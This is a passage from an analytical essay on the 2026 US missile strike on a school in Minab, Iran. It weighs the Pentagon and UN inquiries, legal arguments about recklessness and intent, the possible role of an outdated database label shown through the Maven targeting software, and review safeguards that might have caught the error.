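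It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished its inquiry. In June, Iran Herald's *Critics fear U.S. may bury the truth of Minab* relayed a *Guardian* report that the Pentagon had finished it but released nothing. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cited CNN as reporting that the last phase had not begun.

Bloomberg's September report of overreliance on AI seems to contradict Semafor's account, but both could be partly right. An analyst may have left an old label in the database, Maven may have displayed it as part of a convincing plan, and reviewers may then have trusted the plan. Just Security raised this possibility in March, warning that software could have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". No published evidence shows that this happened. Semafor argues that AI could have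 found the school, but that doesn't show that the system in use was being used to look for schools.

### The UN mission and the dispute over recklessness

In a report published on 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The mission had received no answers from Washington and had not seen the full results of the American inquiry.

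Its two findings are hard to combine. An indiscriminate attack is, roughly, one that its planners do not or cannot direct at a particular military target. At Minab, the missile apparently hit the building its planners had chosen, but they were wrong about what it was. Recklessness is one way to connect the findings. If planners knew their information might be badly out of date and fired without checking, they did not properly try to distinguish a military building from a civilian one. In March, Amnesty International (2026) described a possible failure of this kind as recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack. Kumar also argues that recklessness may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school.

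Just Security reads the Rome Statute more strictly, as requiring intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not be enough for a conviction. It considers neglect of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

The reported warnings matter a great deal because someone who read a warning and dismissed it knew there was a risk, while someone who never thought about the age of an entry may have been negligent. But Press TV's summary of the CNN report refers to targets in Iran generally, and a general warning about old intelligence is weaker evidence of that knowledge than a warning about this building.

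Lawyers also doubted the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's analysis, even though the writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Two days before the report came out, Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued that the law of armed conflict is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after civilians die. The Rendulic rule is one reason to agree, because a verdict depends on what the attackers knew, which outsiders seldom learn quickly.

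On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cited officials involved in the American inquiry as saying that the US knew within hours that its own forces were responsible. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examined the evidence on whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict. Their *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), published the next day, addressed American accountability.

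### What a different aid could have changed

Conditions had changed at Minab, as they had in the flood officer's valley when fields were paved. But the change at Minab had been visible for years to anyone who compared old and new images.

An aid that showed alternatives could have set two explanations side by side:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is still part of the base | The label in the database | From before the site was divided in 2013–2016 |
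| The building is now a school | Fence, public entrances, sports field, online presence | Still visible in February 2026 |

The dates would probably have helped more than the list. Suppose that each year, 2% of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use. After ten years, about 18% of the original labels (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would be wrong, though they would look the same on the screen as when an analyst entered them. The real rate may be much lower, but a reviewer who sees only "military" has no reason to think about how often buildings change use.

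The dates help only if the database records when someone last looked at the building. If it records only when someone last edited the entry, correcting a spelling mistake could make a ten-year-old label look new. The aid also needs a source for the second explanation. The Decoder mentions a proposal to check the database automatically against public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. A check like this could have found the school without any judgement about whether to strike.

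If the CNN report is right, however, the database already carried a warning that some of its information was old, and commanders went ahead anyway, so a clearer display would not have fixed the problem. An aid could instead keep an old entry out of the plan until a named person had confirmed the building's current use. Skipping the check would then be a recorded decision. The rule would work only if commanders gave that person enough time and accepted the answer. With hundreds of targets a day, the people checking might also start to confirm entries without looking, much as doctors dismiss most drug alerts.

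### Faults that do not depend on hindsight

We can adapt the test for the flood officer's list of possible problems by asking whether the same decision would have been wrong for every target with an equally old label, including those that turned out to be military. Suppose a list has 400 entries that are ten years old, and only 0.1% of such buildings change use each year. About four of the 400 would now be civilian. Checking them all at an hour each would take 400 hours, or one working week for ten people. That is a small effort compared with the risk of hitting four civilian buildings, so skipping the check would be wrong even if every missile hit a barracks.

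The danger of relying on outdated information was also known long before Minab. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map. The strongest remaining criticism is therefore of the organisation, which reportedly let such an old label into a plan for a fixed target without checking that it was still correct. The attackers also chose when the war began, so they had more control over how long they could spend checking than an officer facing a rising river.

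Judgements about individuals are less certain. A reviewer who saw only a recent image, with no older one to compare it with, may have had little reason to suspect anything. The blue and pink walls look more obvious now that everyone knows the building was a school. The fault may lie with whoever designed a review without that comparison. The analyst's note counts against a commander only if the commander received it or should have ordered a search that would have found it. Otherwise it is evidence against the people who ran the database.

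A commander who saw a specific warning, had time to act on it and bypassed it would be at fault regardless of what the missile hit. An investigator would need to know what the warning said and how many others appeared with it. If every entry on the list carried the same warning, the commander may have learned nothing specific to this building, but would still have known that the whole list needed checking.

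No published evidence shows that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school, and inferring that someone did because the evidence now looks so clear would be hindsight. The later missile is a separate question because the first had already hit. If the people responsible could see children or rescuers and still had time to stop the later missile, they had new information and a new decision to make, but not if both missiles were already on their way.
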